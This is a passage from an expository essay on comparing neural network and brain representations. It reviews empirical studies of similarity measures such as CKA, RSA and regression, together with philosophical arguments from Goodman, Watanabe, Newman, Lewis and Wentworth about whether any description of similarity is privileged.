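The low scores for BERT are harder to interpret, because either the measures missed a difference or the training produced less of one than intended. Klabunde and colleagues confirmed from the models' performance that the groups behaved as planned, but they acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns. Their tests also use only the last hidden layer, except for the test that compares layers.

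### A known network in place of the brain

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well they predict brain recordings, hoping that the best predictor works like the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) began *System Identification of Neural Systems* by observing that the networks' scores are very close. When they scored networks with quite different designs on recordings from macaques, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03 in three of four visual areas.

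Researchers tested whether these scores could identify the right design by replacing the brain with a network. The six candidates were AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, which are convolutional; CORnet-S, which has feedback connections; ViT-B/32, a transformer; and MLP-Mixer-B/16, which mixes information across patches of the image without attention. For most targets, they trained a second copy of one candidate from different starting weights and treated 3,000 of its units per layer as if they were recorded neurons. The candidate with the same design as the target should get the highest score.

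Linear regression identified the correct design for most layers, but not for several in VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Given activations from ResNet18, for example, it sometimes scored CORnet-S higher than ResNet18. A neuroscientist would have concluded from this that the target had feedback connections, which ResNet18 lacks. CKA ranked the correct design first for every target, although some other designs scored nearly as high.

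These were favourable conditions, since the activations had no noise and the right design was always among the candidates. Han and colleagues then removed the right design and tested only whether the scores could distinguish convolution from attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets. CKA scores did not differ significantly between the two families for 15 of the target layers, and regression scores did not for 10. The families' scores overlapped at almost every layer, so the result of comparing just one network from each could depend on which two were chosen.

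The images mattered too. Han and colleagues measured how clearly the right candidate stood out by

(own score − average of the others) / (own score + average of the others)

If the right candidate scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the value is 0.14. It was lower for pictures of texture and noise than for photographs or drawn objects, even in early layers. The paper attributes this to the kind of image, but there were only 135 texture and noise images, against at least 3,000 of each other kind. With so few images, a regression has little data to fit and ordinary CKA gives high scores by chance, which pushes all the candidates' scores closer together.

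When a measure picks the wrong design, for example because CORnet-S predicts a ResNet18 better than a second ResNet18 does, its score may still describe the activations accurately. The mistake is inferring architecture from activations, because networks with different designs can learn similar representations, and retrained copies of one design can learn different ones. Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, so a score at that level can't show that a model shares the brain's design.

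### Recovering the network that made the choices

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a similar test with realistic noise and behaviour instead of neural recordings. They used a dataset of 4.7 million judgments in which people saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. People often disagree, so the majority choice of 29 people matches the choice of a thirtieth only 67.8% of the time.

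To predict such choices from a network, they first multiply its activations X by a matrix W and take inner products between images, so that S(a, b) is the similarity of images a and b. The probability that a is the odd one out is then

e^(S(b,c)/T) / (e^(S(a,b)/T) + e^(S(a,c)/T) + e^(S(b,c)/T))

If b and c are the most similar pair, a is the likely choice. T sets how random the choices are. For each of 20 networks, Avitan and Golan fitted W to the human data, then adjusted T so that the simulated choices varied as much as people's do.

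They then had one network generate choices, fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch, and checked which best predicted held-out choices. If the method works, the network that generated the choices should predict them best. They repeated this 600 times for each of 18 dataset sizes. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time.

With a few thousand choices to learn from, the method identified the right network less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000, less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it was still right less than 80% of the time, and adding more data was no longer helping much. The method was also biased toward one network, a version of CLIP, which it often chose when another network had generated the data.

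The toy networks show how a flexible map can cause this. Suppose A makes the choices. If W may be any matrix, it can divide B's second unit by ten, so that B predicts exactly the same choices as A. Only a penalty on W could then distinguish the two networks. Avitan and Golan used a penalty that favours leaving the activations unchanged except for their overall scale, which would give A a slight advantage when data are scarce. Without fitting W, the two networks predict different choices.

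Fitting makes real networks more alike, although they aren't exact linear copies of one another. Networks whose geometry changed most during fitting to the human data, and those with a high effective dimension afterward, were the hardest to recover. Limiting every network to 500 principal components, so that each had the same number of weights to fit, didn't improve recovery.

Restricting W makes the right network easier to identify, but all the networks then predict people less accurately. With an unrestricted W, several came close to the limit set by human disagreement, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher interested only in prediction would choose the unrestricted W, which is the worst choice for finding out which network's representation is most like ours.

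The exact percentages depend on the 20 networks chosen. When Avitan and Golan added ten more, recovery levelled off near 70%. The results also come from one behavioural task, and Avitan and Golan say these results don't show how serious the problem is for neural recordings. Comparisons with people are also difficult because the human mind, which produced the data, isn't among the candidates.

### A known algorithm

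In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) used networks whose workings they could largely reconstruct. They trained two-layer transformers to complete strings of brackets. After "[]([]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The language had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

Earlier researchers had described how a two-layer transformer can solve this. The first layer counts how many brackets are still open at each position, which is the depth. The second finds the latest opening bracket at the current depth by matching a query vector at the current position with key vectors at earlier ones. The trained networks appeared to work roughly this way, so networks with similar keys and queries should make similar predictions.

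Friedman and colleagues varied the width from 16 to 256 units and trained three networks of each width from different starting weights. Wider networks had more similar keys and queries according to CKA, but they agreed less often about the closing bracket on strings unlike those in training. PWCCA and Procrustes gave different results from CKA.

Some of the rise in CKA could be due to its tendency to increase with width, which calibration is meant to remove, and Friedman and colleagues report no such correction. Their own explanation is that keys and queries alone don't determine the predictions. When they compared the output of the second layer's feedforward block instead, CKA followed the agreement in predictions more closely during training. If so, CKA measured the similarity of the keys and queries correctly, but the researchers, despite having a good idea of the algorithm, were mistaken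 to expect those components to account for behaviour on unfamiliar strings.

### Exact solutions

In a linear network with one hidden layer, researchers can work out exactly how function relates to representation. Raghu and colleagues' argument for CCA applies here, since the output weights can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden layer. If A's output is the sum of its two units, and B's is the sum of its first unit and a tenth of its second, the two networks compute the same function, although the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.71. Networks with identical hidden layers can also compute different functions if their output weights differ.

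*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every way such a network can reach the lowest possible training error. Most of these solutions barely constrain the hidden layer, but the table of similarities between inputs is fixed within two groups, the solutions that minimise the size of the weights and those that minimise a norm of the representation. In an example where the items belonged to a tree of categories, the solutions with a minimal representation norm showed the tree clearly, while those with minimal weights showed it only weakly because their geometry also reflected the random input codes.

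Braun and colleagues then moved at random among solutions for two different functions and compared their hidden layers. Among unconstrained solutions, the RSA correlation drifted in and out of statistical significance by chance. Among solutions of either special group, it was stable, and it was perfect whenever the function was the same. With linear regression, unconstrained hidden layers could predict those of networks that computed other functions, while the hidden layer of a minimal-weight network could fail to predict that of an unconstrained network that computed the same function.

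Trained networks often have similar representations, which is puzzling if function constrains the representation so little. Braun and colleagues suggest that the special solutions have a practical advantage, since small random changes to the weights disturb them less. For example, if a chain of three units has to reproduce its input, its two weights must satisfy w₁w₂ = 1. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to each weight gives the output, for an input of 1, a variance of about (w₁² + w₂²)σ². This is about 2σ² if both weights are 1, and about 100σ² if they are 10 and 0.1. Noise in the input has the same effect on the output in both cases, because it is multiplied by w₁w₂, which is 1.

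On this account, two networks may have similar representations because they share a need for robustness as well as a task. The proofs cover only linear networks, and Braun and colleagues rely on simulations for nonlinear ones.

Ordinary training settings can also determine which representation a network learns. Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, trained linear networks on the same task from starting weights of different sizes. All of them learned the task, but how similar they were under RSA depended on the size of the starting weights. Wide networks trained on two different tasks looked different if they started with small weights and the same if they started with large ones.

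Grant and colleagues conclude that methodological choices can reverse the result of a comparison. Their published examples keep the measure fixed and vary the networks' width and starting weights, which changes the representations themselves. When a wide layer starts with large random weights, training hardly alters it, and it roughly preserves the distances between the inputs. Two such layers look alike because both resemble the inputs, regardless of what the later layers have learned to do. RSA measures this similarity correctly, and the error lies only in inferring from similar geometry that the networks perform similar tasks.

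### When measures disagree

Different similarity measures can give different results for the same networks. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine kinds of recurrent network, which process a sequence step by step, with recordings from two areas of monkeys' frontal cortex. The measures differed on which networks came closest to the recordings, and on whether the networks did better than the baselines, which were altered copies of the recordings.

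To find out what raises each score, Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and gradually adjusted them until they scored nearly 1 against a recording of a monkey's neural activity. As the score rose, they tested how well a linear classifier could identify the monkey's task from the numbers. In one experiment, the classifier had to tell whether the monkey was supposed to attend to the colour or the movement of a cloud of dots.

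The score needed to recover most of the task information in one recording ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. The Procrustes score needed, converted from an angle to a scale of 0 to 1, also varied between recordings, from just over 0.5 for one to more than 0.8 for another. In the second recording, CKA came close to 1 while the classifier still did worse than on the real neurons.

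Cloos and colleagues explain the difference by replacing one principal component with noise of equal variance. If the components have variances λᵢ and component k is the one replaced, the scores between the original and the altered copy are approximately

CKA: 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²

Procrustes cosine: 1 − λₖ / Σλᵢ

Suppose a representation has two components, which account for 90% and 10% of its variance, and the weaker one encodes which task a monkey is doing. Replacing the weaker component with noise destroys that information. CKA between the original and altered representations is still 0.99, while the Procrustes cosine falls to 0.90 and the score based on the corresponding angle falls to 0.71.

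CKA's score is correct here, since the component with most of the variance does match. More data wouldn't bring the two scores together, and which one to prefer depends on whether weak components matter for the question. Regression without held-out data also scored close to 1 while task information was missing. That score may be partly an estimation error, because free weights can fit chance patterns. But at some penalty settings, regression tested on new conditions failed as well.

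The adjusted numbers don't come from a trained network, so these experiments show that a high score is possible without the task information, but not how often this happens. On one recording, Cloos and colleagues also adjusted the Procrustes and CKA scores together to see which combinations were possible. A high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but the Procrustes score could vary widely when CKA was high.

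Soni and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in comparisons of networks with brains. Their title states that the conclusions "are profoundly impacted by the similarity measure", and, like Klabunde and colleagues, they call for agreed standards. Cloos and colleagues propose interpreting each score in its own setting, which researchers can do without waiting for standards. For example, if a model scores 0.8 against a brain recording, a researcher can adjust random numbers until they also score 0.8, then test how much information about the task a classifier can extract from them.

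## Whether any description is privileged

When CKA and the Procrustes cosine give conflicting results for the same two representations, as in Cloos and colleagues' example, more data won't show which measure to prefer. If one way of describing the networks were better founded than the others, it could settle the question. Several philosophers have argued that none is, because whether things are alike depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. Their examples were things like emeralds and swans, however, and not all of their arguments apply to networks.

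### Similar in what respect?

Nelson Goodman made the best-known case against a privileged description in a 1972 essay, later published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). Everything would be similar to everything else if sharing one property were enough, and no two things would be similar if they had to share every property, so someone has to choose which properties count. That choice depends on their interests. Goodman imagines three glasses, two of colourless liquid and one of red. The colourless liquids look more alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would group it with the plain water.

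Measuring distances still involves choosing a description. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the C an octave higher, but the two Cs may well sound more alike. Goodman accepts that pitches can be ordered and their closeness measured, but points out that there are several legitimate orders. Similarly, a network's activations are fixed numbers, but a researcher can measure the distances between them in more than one geometry.

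Goodman also compares similarity with motion. "It moves" is incomplete until someone names a frame of reference. A claim of similarity likewise needs someone to name the respect in which two things are similar, but once they do, the word "similar" is redundant. If a linear probe can read shape from both A and B, calling them similar in that respect adds nothing. This objection is weaker against a graded score such as a CKA of 0.71, which isn't a list of shared properties. But anyone who knows the formula, the inputs and the score still learns nothing more from hearing that the networks are "similar".

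### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that counting every property, instead of choosing some, makes every pair of things equally alike.

Take the toy networks' four inputs: a blue circle, a red circle, a blue square and a red square. If a predicate is just a set of inputs, there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates, because each input is either in the set or not. A predicate that is true of both input 1 and input 2 may or may not be true of input 3, and may or may not be true of input 4. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 predicates:

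{1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4}

The same argument applies to any two inputs, so every pair shares exactly four properties. Among n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, a count Goodman also gives. Because the count is the same for every pair, by this measure a duckling is as similar to a swan as another swan is.

A blue circle seems more like a red circle than like a red square because we count only the predicates "circle", "square", "blue" and "red". The blue circle shares one of these with the red circle and none with the red square. But if we add "blue circle or red square" and "red circle or blue square", each of the six pairs of inputs shares exactly one predicate. The added predicates describe whether A's two units respond alike, which is the property that a linear probe couldn't read from A. Logic alone gives no reason to exclude them, even if they seem contrived.

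Counting every predicate would also make all of a network's inputs equally far apart. If a network had 16 units, one for each predicate, any two inputs would differ in exactly eight of them, so every distance would be √8 and RSA would have no variation to correlate. This doesn't happen in real networks because they don't weight every predicate equally; Network A, for example, has units for only two.

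The problem returns if we compare networks by counting the labellings that a probe can recover. An unrestricted probe can recover all 16 from A, from B and from network C, which adds the product of A's units, so the count does not distinguish the three networks. A linear classifier can recover 14 from A or B and 16 from C. Harvey and colleagues showed that linear CKA also averages over all labellings without preferring any. It still distinguishes networks because its penalty on large weights makes some labellings easier to read from a given network than others.

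### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that physics reveals only the structure of the unobserved world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge, because any collection of the right size has relations that fit any given pattern.

For example, network A's four inputs form a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of 1.41. We can number four teacups from 1 to 4 and define the "distance" between two cups as the distance between the inputs with those numbers. Under this definition, the cups have the same structure as A's inputs, wherever they stand on the table. We could do this with any four objects, so someone who learns that some relation among the cups has this structure learns only that there are four cups.

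RSA avoids Newman's objection because the researcher chooses the relation in advance, such as Euclidean distance between activations, and uses the shared inputs to pair the points. A and B can therefore fail to match, and their correlation is only 0.50. The objection applies again if the researcher may choose any map after seeing the networks, as in Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted alignment maps.

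Naming the relation to be compared can be informative even without a known pairing. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched the categories of an image model with those of a language model using only the distances within each model. For ten categories, they checked all of the about 3.6 million possible pairings and matched the categories with up to 100% accuracy. They also used the method to build a CIFAR-10 classifier without any paired data, and it labelled 51.1% of the images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. This would have been impossible if the distances carried no more information than the number of categories.

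### Grue

Goodman's other well-known argument uses an invented word, "grue". In Ramidi and Scharp's version, something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, but we expect those first observed in 2060 to be green, and therefore not grue. The problem is to explain what justifies this expectation.

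Whether "green" or "grue" seems the simpler term depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Goodman shows this by adding "bleen", which swaps green and blue in the definition of "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before then. To that person, "green" would look as contrived as "grue" does to us.

Quine (1969) suggests that we prefer "green" because two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones of which only one is green. But he doubts the scientific standing of a general notion of similarity. Goodman thinks our habits of prediction may instead help determine what we count as similar. If so, similarity can't serve as an independent test of the vocabulary.

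Ramidi and Scharp use grue to argue against the Platonic representation hypothesis. They accept that models of text, images, sound and brain activity share a structure, but they reject the claim that this structure represents the fundamental structure of reality. They treat as separate the claims that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, and that it is becoming more accurate. Two models may agree about "green" even if green is as awkward to define in fundamental terms as grue. Models can also agree about things that don't exist. For example, the word for "dragon" lies near the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese. Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared structure to patterns in human experience, which influence the texts and pictures people produce.

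This is a good argument against treating agreement as evidence of fundamental reality. But Huh and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't need that step, since models could converge on the statistics of ordinary events even if those events aren't fundamental. Ramidi and Scharp also infer too quickly from successful linear maps that two spaces have nearly the same structure. A linear map takes A to B even though their distances differ, and with enough units it can fit almost anything.

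### What changes when a mechanism reads the activations

OthelloGPT provides a real case that resembles grue. The labels "mine" and "yours" relate to "black" and "white" as "grue" and "bleen" relate to "green" and "blue", except that they depend on whose turn it is rather than on the date. Each pair can be defined using the other pair and whose turn it is, so there is no logical reason to prefer either pair.

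*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes on the activations of an Othello-playing network classify discs as "mine" or "yours" much more accurately than as "black" or "white". Since the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, "mine" and "yours" are available to it more directly. Later layers respond to activations in some ways and not others, and this is a reason to prefer some descriptions of a network. An emerald has no comparable part that responds to its colour and could favour "green" over "grue".

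Goodman's demand that we say in what respect two things are alike still applies to every comparison of networks. Watanabe's theorem is a problem only for comparisons that count all labellings equally, and Newman's objection only for those that allow any relation or map. The network's mechanism can exclude many labellings and maps because the network can't use them.

Two networks have two mechanisms, so the researcher has to choose which one should read the activations. Suppose A's later layers add the units directly, while B's divide its second unit by ten before adding. A and B are equivalent when we judge each representation by its own later layers. If we connect both to A's later layers, B sets off false alarms, even though each network's activations are the same in both comparisons.

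### One geometry, several mechanisms

Neuroscientists often want to infer a mechanism from a similarity score. Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA alone can't support this inference.

Different distances depend on different aspects of the activity. Suppose one image produces the activations (1, 2, 3) and another produces (2, 4, 6). Their correlation distance is 0, because the pattern across units is the same. Their Euclidean distance is 3.74, because the second response is twice as strong. Correlation distance therefore leaves out relevant information if a later brain area uses the overall strength of the response to recognise objects, and Euclidean distance includes irrelevant information if it doesn't. Researchers use both, usually without checking whether response strength matters for the task.

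Grujičić's main example is a 2014 study by Ramírez and colleagues of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. They showed people faces turned to five different angles and tested whether neurons each prefer a single angle or respond alike to mirror-image angles, such as 45 degrees to the left and to the right. Correlation distance supported the single-angle hypothesis, while Euclidean distance didn't distinguish between the two. The choice of distance can therefore affect a scientific conclusion. The study is weaker evidence that the distances identify different mechanisms, because Euclidean distance didn't support the mirror-image hypothesis.

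The second reason is that two systems can have the same geometry while responding to different things, as Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated with planted pixels. Grujičić's example is that people rely heavily on shape to recognise objects, while many image networks rely on texture.

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is whatever inside the network does the representing, such as a unit or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as fur. Interpretability researchers often call both "features". RSA compares vehicles, so a conclusion about content needs further evidence. Fodor and Lepore made a similar objection to Churchland.

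Grujičić suggests testing whether networks that score as similar also make similar errors, including on unusual images such as silhouettes. A better test would be to alter the activity and see what happens to recognition. These tests could reduce the number of possible mechanisms, so the problem is with relying on RSA alone. Grujičić also blames the networks, because their designers build in few hypotheses about how the brain represents objects. A model could instead include an explicit hypothesis, for example that some cells respond to particular views of an object and later cells combine them. Fewer mechanisms could then explain a match.

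### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis held that some descriptions are objectively better than others. In work from 1983 and 1984, he argued that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that sharing them makes things objectively similar. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how simply they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Green is therefore more natural than grue, whatever language we speak. Lewis also used this idea to answer an argument by Hilary Putnam that resembles Newman's earlier one. He replied that, among all the relations with the right structure, the natural ones are the best candidates for what a theory describes.

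It is hard to tell which properties are natural. We can't check directly, and someone who grew up speaking of grue would presumably count grue as natural. Ramidi and Scharp add that many useful words, such as "hot" and "cold", don't seem to pick out anything fundamental. The same lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to a hand that has been in hot water.

Even a complete list of natural properties wouldn't settle what a network represents. Shape may be a more natural property than the position of a planted pixel, but Dujmović and colleagues' networks used the pixel. Lewis's theory could rank descriptions of the world, but anyone comparing networks also has to establish which of those descriptions each network uses.

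### What later layers can use

Harding instead starts from the network, and counts only the probes that could stand in for its later layers. On this view, stretching or rotating a representation matters only if the later layers can't compensate for it. Grujičić relies on the same standard when asking whether a later brain area uses the strength of a response.

However, "can use" is ambiguous. If it covers everything that later layers can extract, the image itself already represents dogs as well as any hidden layer does, because a good classifier can identify a dog from the pixels. We could instead count only what the next layer can extract with weighted sums and one simple non-linear step. This is stricter, but the number of layers to include is another choice.

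The later layers may also use only part of what they can use. An intervention can show which part, but the result applies only to that network's later layers and to the inputs tested.

### The symmetries of the architecture

Another approach ignores exactly the changes to the activations that a network's design allows without changing its output. Raghu and colleagues use this idea to defend CCA, and Lee and Kondor use it in their theorem about affine maps.

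The changes that preserve a network's function differ from layer to layer. Many hidden layers consist of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of such a unit by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function. A and B differ in exactly this way, so a measure invariant to the symmetries of a ReLU layer would not be affected by the difference.

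Some rotations would change the measure's value. A rotation of 45 degrees moves A's second input from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71), and a ReLU unit can't output −0.71. CKA and the Procrustes cosine do the opposite of what this layer requires, since they change with the stretch but not with rotations.

Unlike a ReLU layer, a transformer's residual stream (the running list of activations that all its layers read from and add to) can be rotated without changing the network's output, because the matrices through which the layers read and write can absorb the rotation. One common normalisation step doesn't prevent this, because it divides the activations by their overall size, which a rotation preserves. The step also scales each unit separately, but the next matrices can absorb those scales. A researcher who compares a ReLU layer with a residual stream therefore has two sets of symmetries and no obvious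 rule for combining them.

Symmetries also don't determine how to score the differences that remain, so CKA and the normalised Procrustes cosine can be invariant to the same changes and still give A and B different scores. A change that doesn't alter a trained network's output may still affect how the network learns, as Kornblith and colleagues argued about rescaling. If separately trained networks repeatedly develop similar individual neurons, a rotation-invariant measure discards a real regularity, even where the architecture permits rotations.

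### What predicts from afar

In his natural abstraction hypothesis, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that the world contains many abstractions on which a wide variety of minds and machines will converge. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps the information relevant to predicting distant things. A gear's atoms are always moving, for example, but its angle of rotation accounts for almost all of its effect on the rest of the machine. If the hypothesis is true, the best vocabulary for comparing two networks would be the summaries that are useful to both because of how the world is structured.

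In later work, Wentworth gives two conditions for a good summary of a system. Once we know the summary, learning about one part of the system should give us almost no further information about the others, and we should be able to recover the summary from any one part. Suppose someone throws a bent coin a thousand times and divides the throws into two batches. The coin's bias meets both conditions, at least approximately, because once we know the bias, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second, and we can estimate the bias from either batch. Wentworth shows that observers who agree in their predictions of the data can translate between summaries that meet such conditions, even if their models differ in other ways. This doesn't establish that most things people care about have such a summary, or that trained networks find it.

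The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that convergence comes mainly from similarities between the observers. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and someone who has never encountered a laptop won't have a concept of one. Memory limits also matter, because a system with enough memory can list every case instead of summarising.

Its clearest example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black or white pixels. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central four-by-four square. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably learn to distinguish top from bottom, and the second to distinguish rim from centre. Suppose each system has one unit that encodes its distinction. Half of the central pixels and half of the rim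 pixels lie in the top half, so the two units are uncorrelated. Their linear CKA over the 36 positions is 0, although both systems receive the same grid in the same form.

A defender of the hypothesis replied beneath the essay that the hypothesis concerns systems with fairly general abilities. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. Weaker systems may use different parts of the same limited set of abstractions. A system could do without those abstractions, but only by using vastly more computation or data. The defender agreed that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general systems failed to converge merely because their goals or constraints differed. Another commenter noted that if both systems played on the same board, each would need the other's distinction to predict the other's moves.

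This reply makes the hypothesis testable but less useful for comparing today's networks. If two networks disagree, a defender can say they aren't general enough. If they agree, the cause may be their shared training data, nearly all of which people produced with their own senses and instruments. *Abstractions are not Natural* mentions a better test, which is to change the systems' goals gradually and measure how quickly their abstractions diverge. If only extreme changes made much difference, the abstractions would be natural in a useful sense.

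### The purpose of the comparison

The remaining answer is that no description is privileged until someone says what the comparison is for. Goodman comes close to this view when he makes similarity depend on context and interests, and Grant and colleagues argue directly that it holds for neural networks.

This makes similarity relative to the question being asked, but not arbitrary, because each question has a definite answer that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. An engineer who wants to move A's alarm to B unchanged should compare the networks unit by unit, and will find that the alarm fails on input 2. If the engineer can fit a linear map first, the stretch doesn't matter. It does matter if the engineer plans to train new probes with a cap on their weights.

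Researchers might choose a purpose after seeing the scores. With dozens of measures available, they can easily find one that supports a preferred conclusion and then describe a use for which it is appropriate. Stating the purpose and the measure in advance would prevent this. Estimation errors, such as ordinary CKA's high scores for wide layers of noise, would still need to be corrected.

A more serious objection is that many comparisons have no practical purpose. Someone who asks whether image models and language models are converging, or whether a network works like the visual cortex, may simply want to know. The goal of understanding the brain doesn't determine whether weak directions should count, or whether the strength of a response matters. To get a definite answer, the researcher has to ask a narrower question, such as whether the two systems make the same mistakes on new images,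 or whether the same intervention has the same effect in both.
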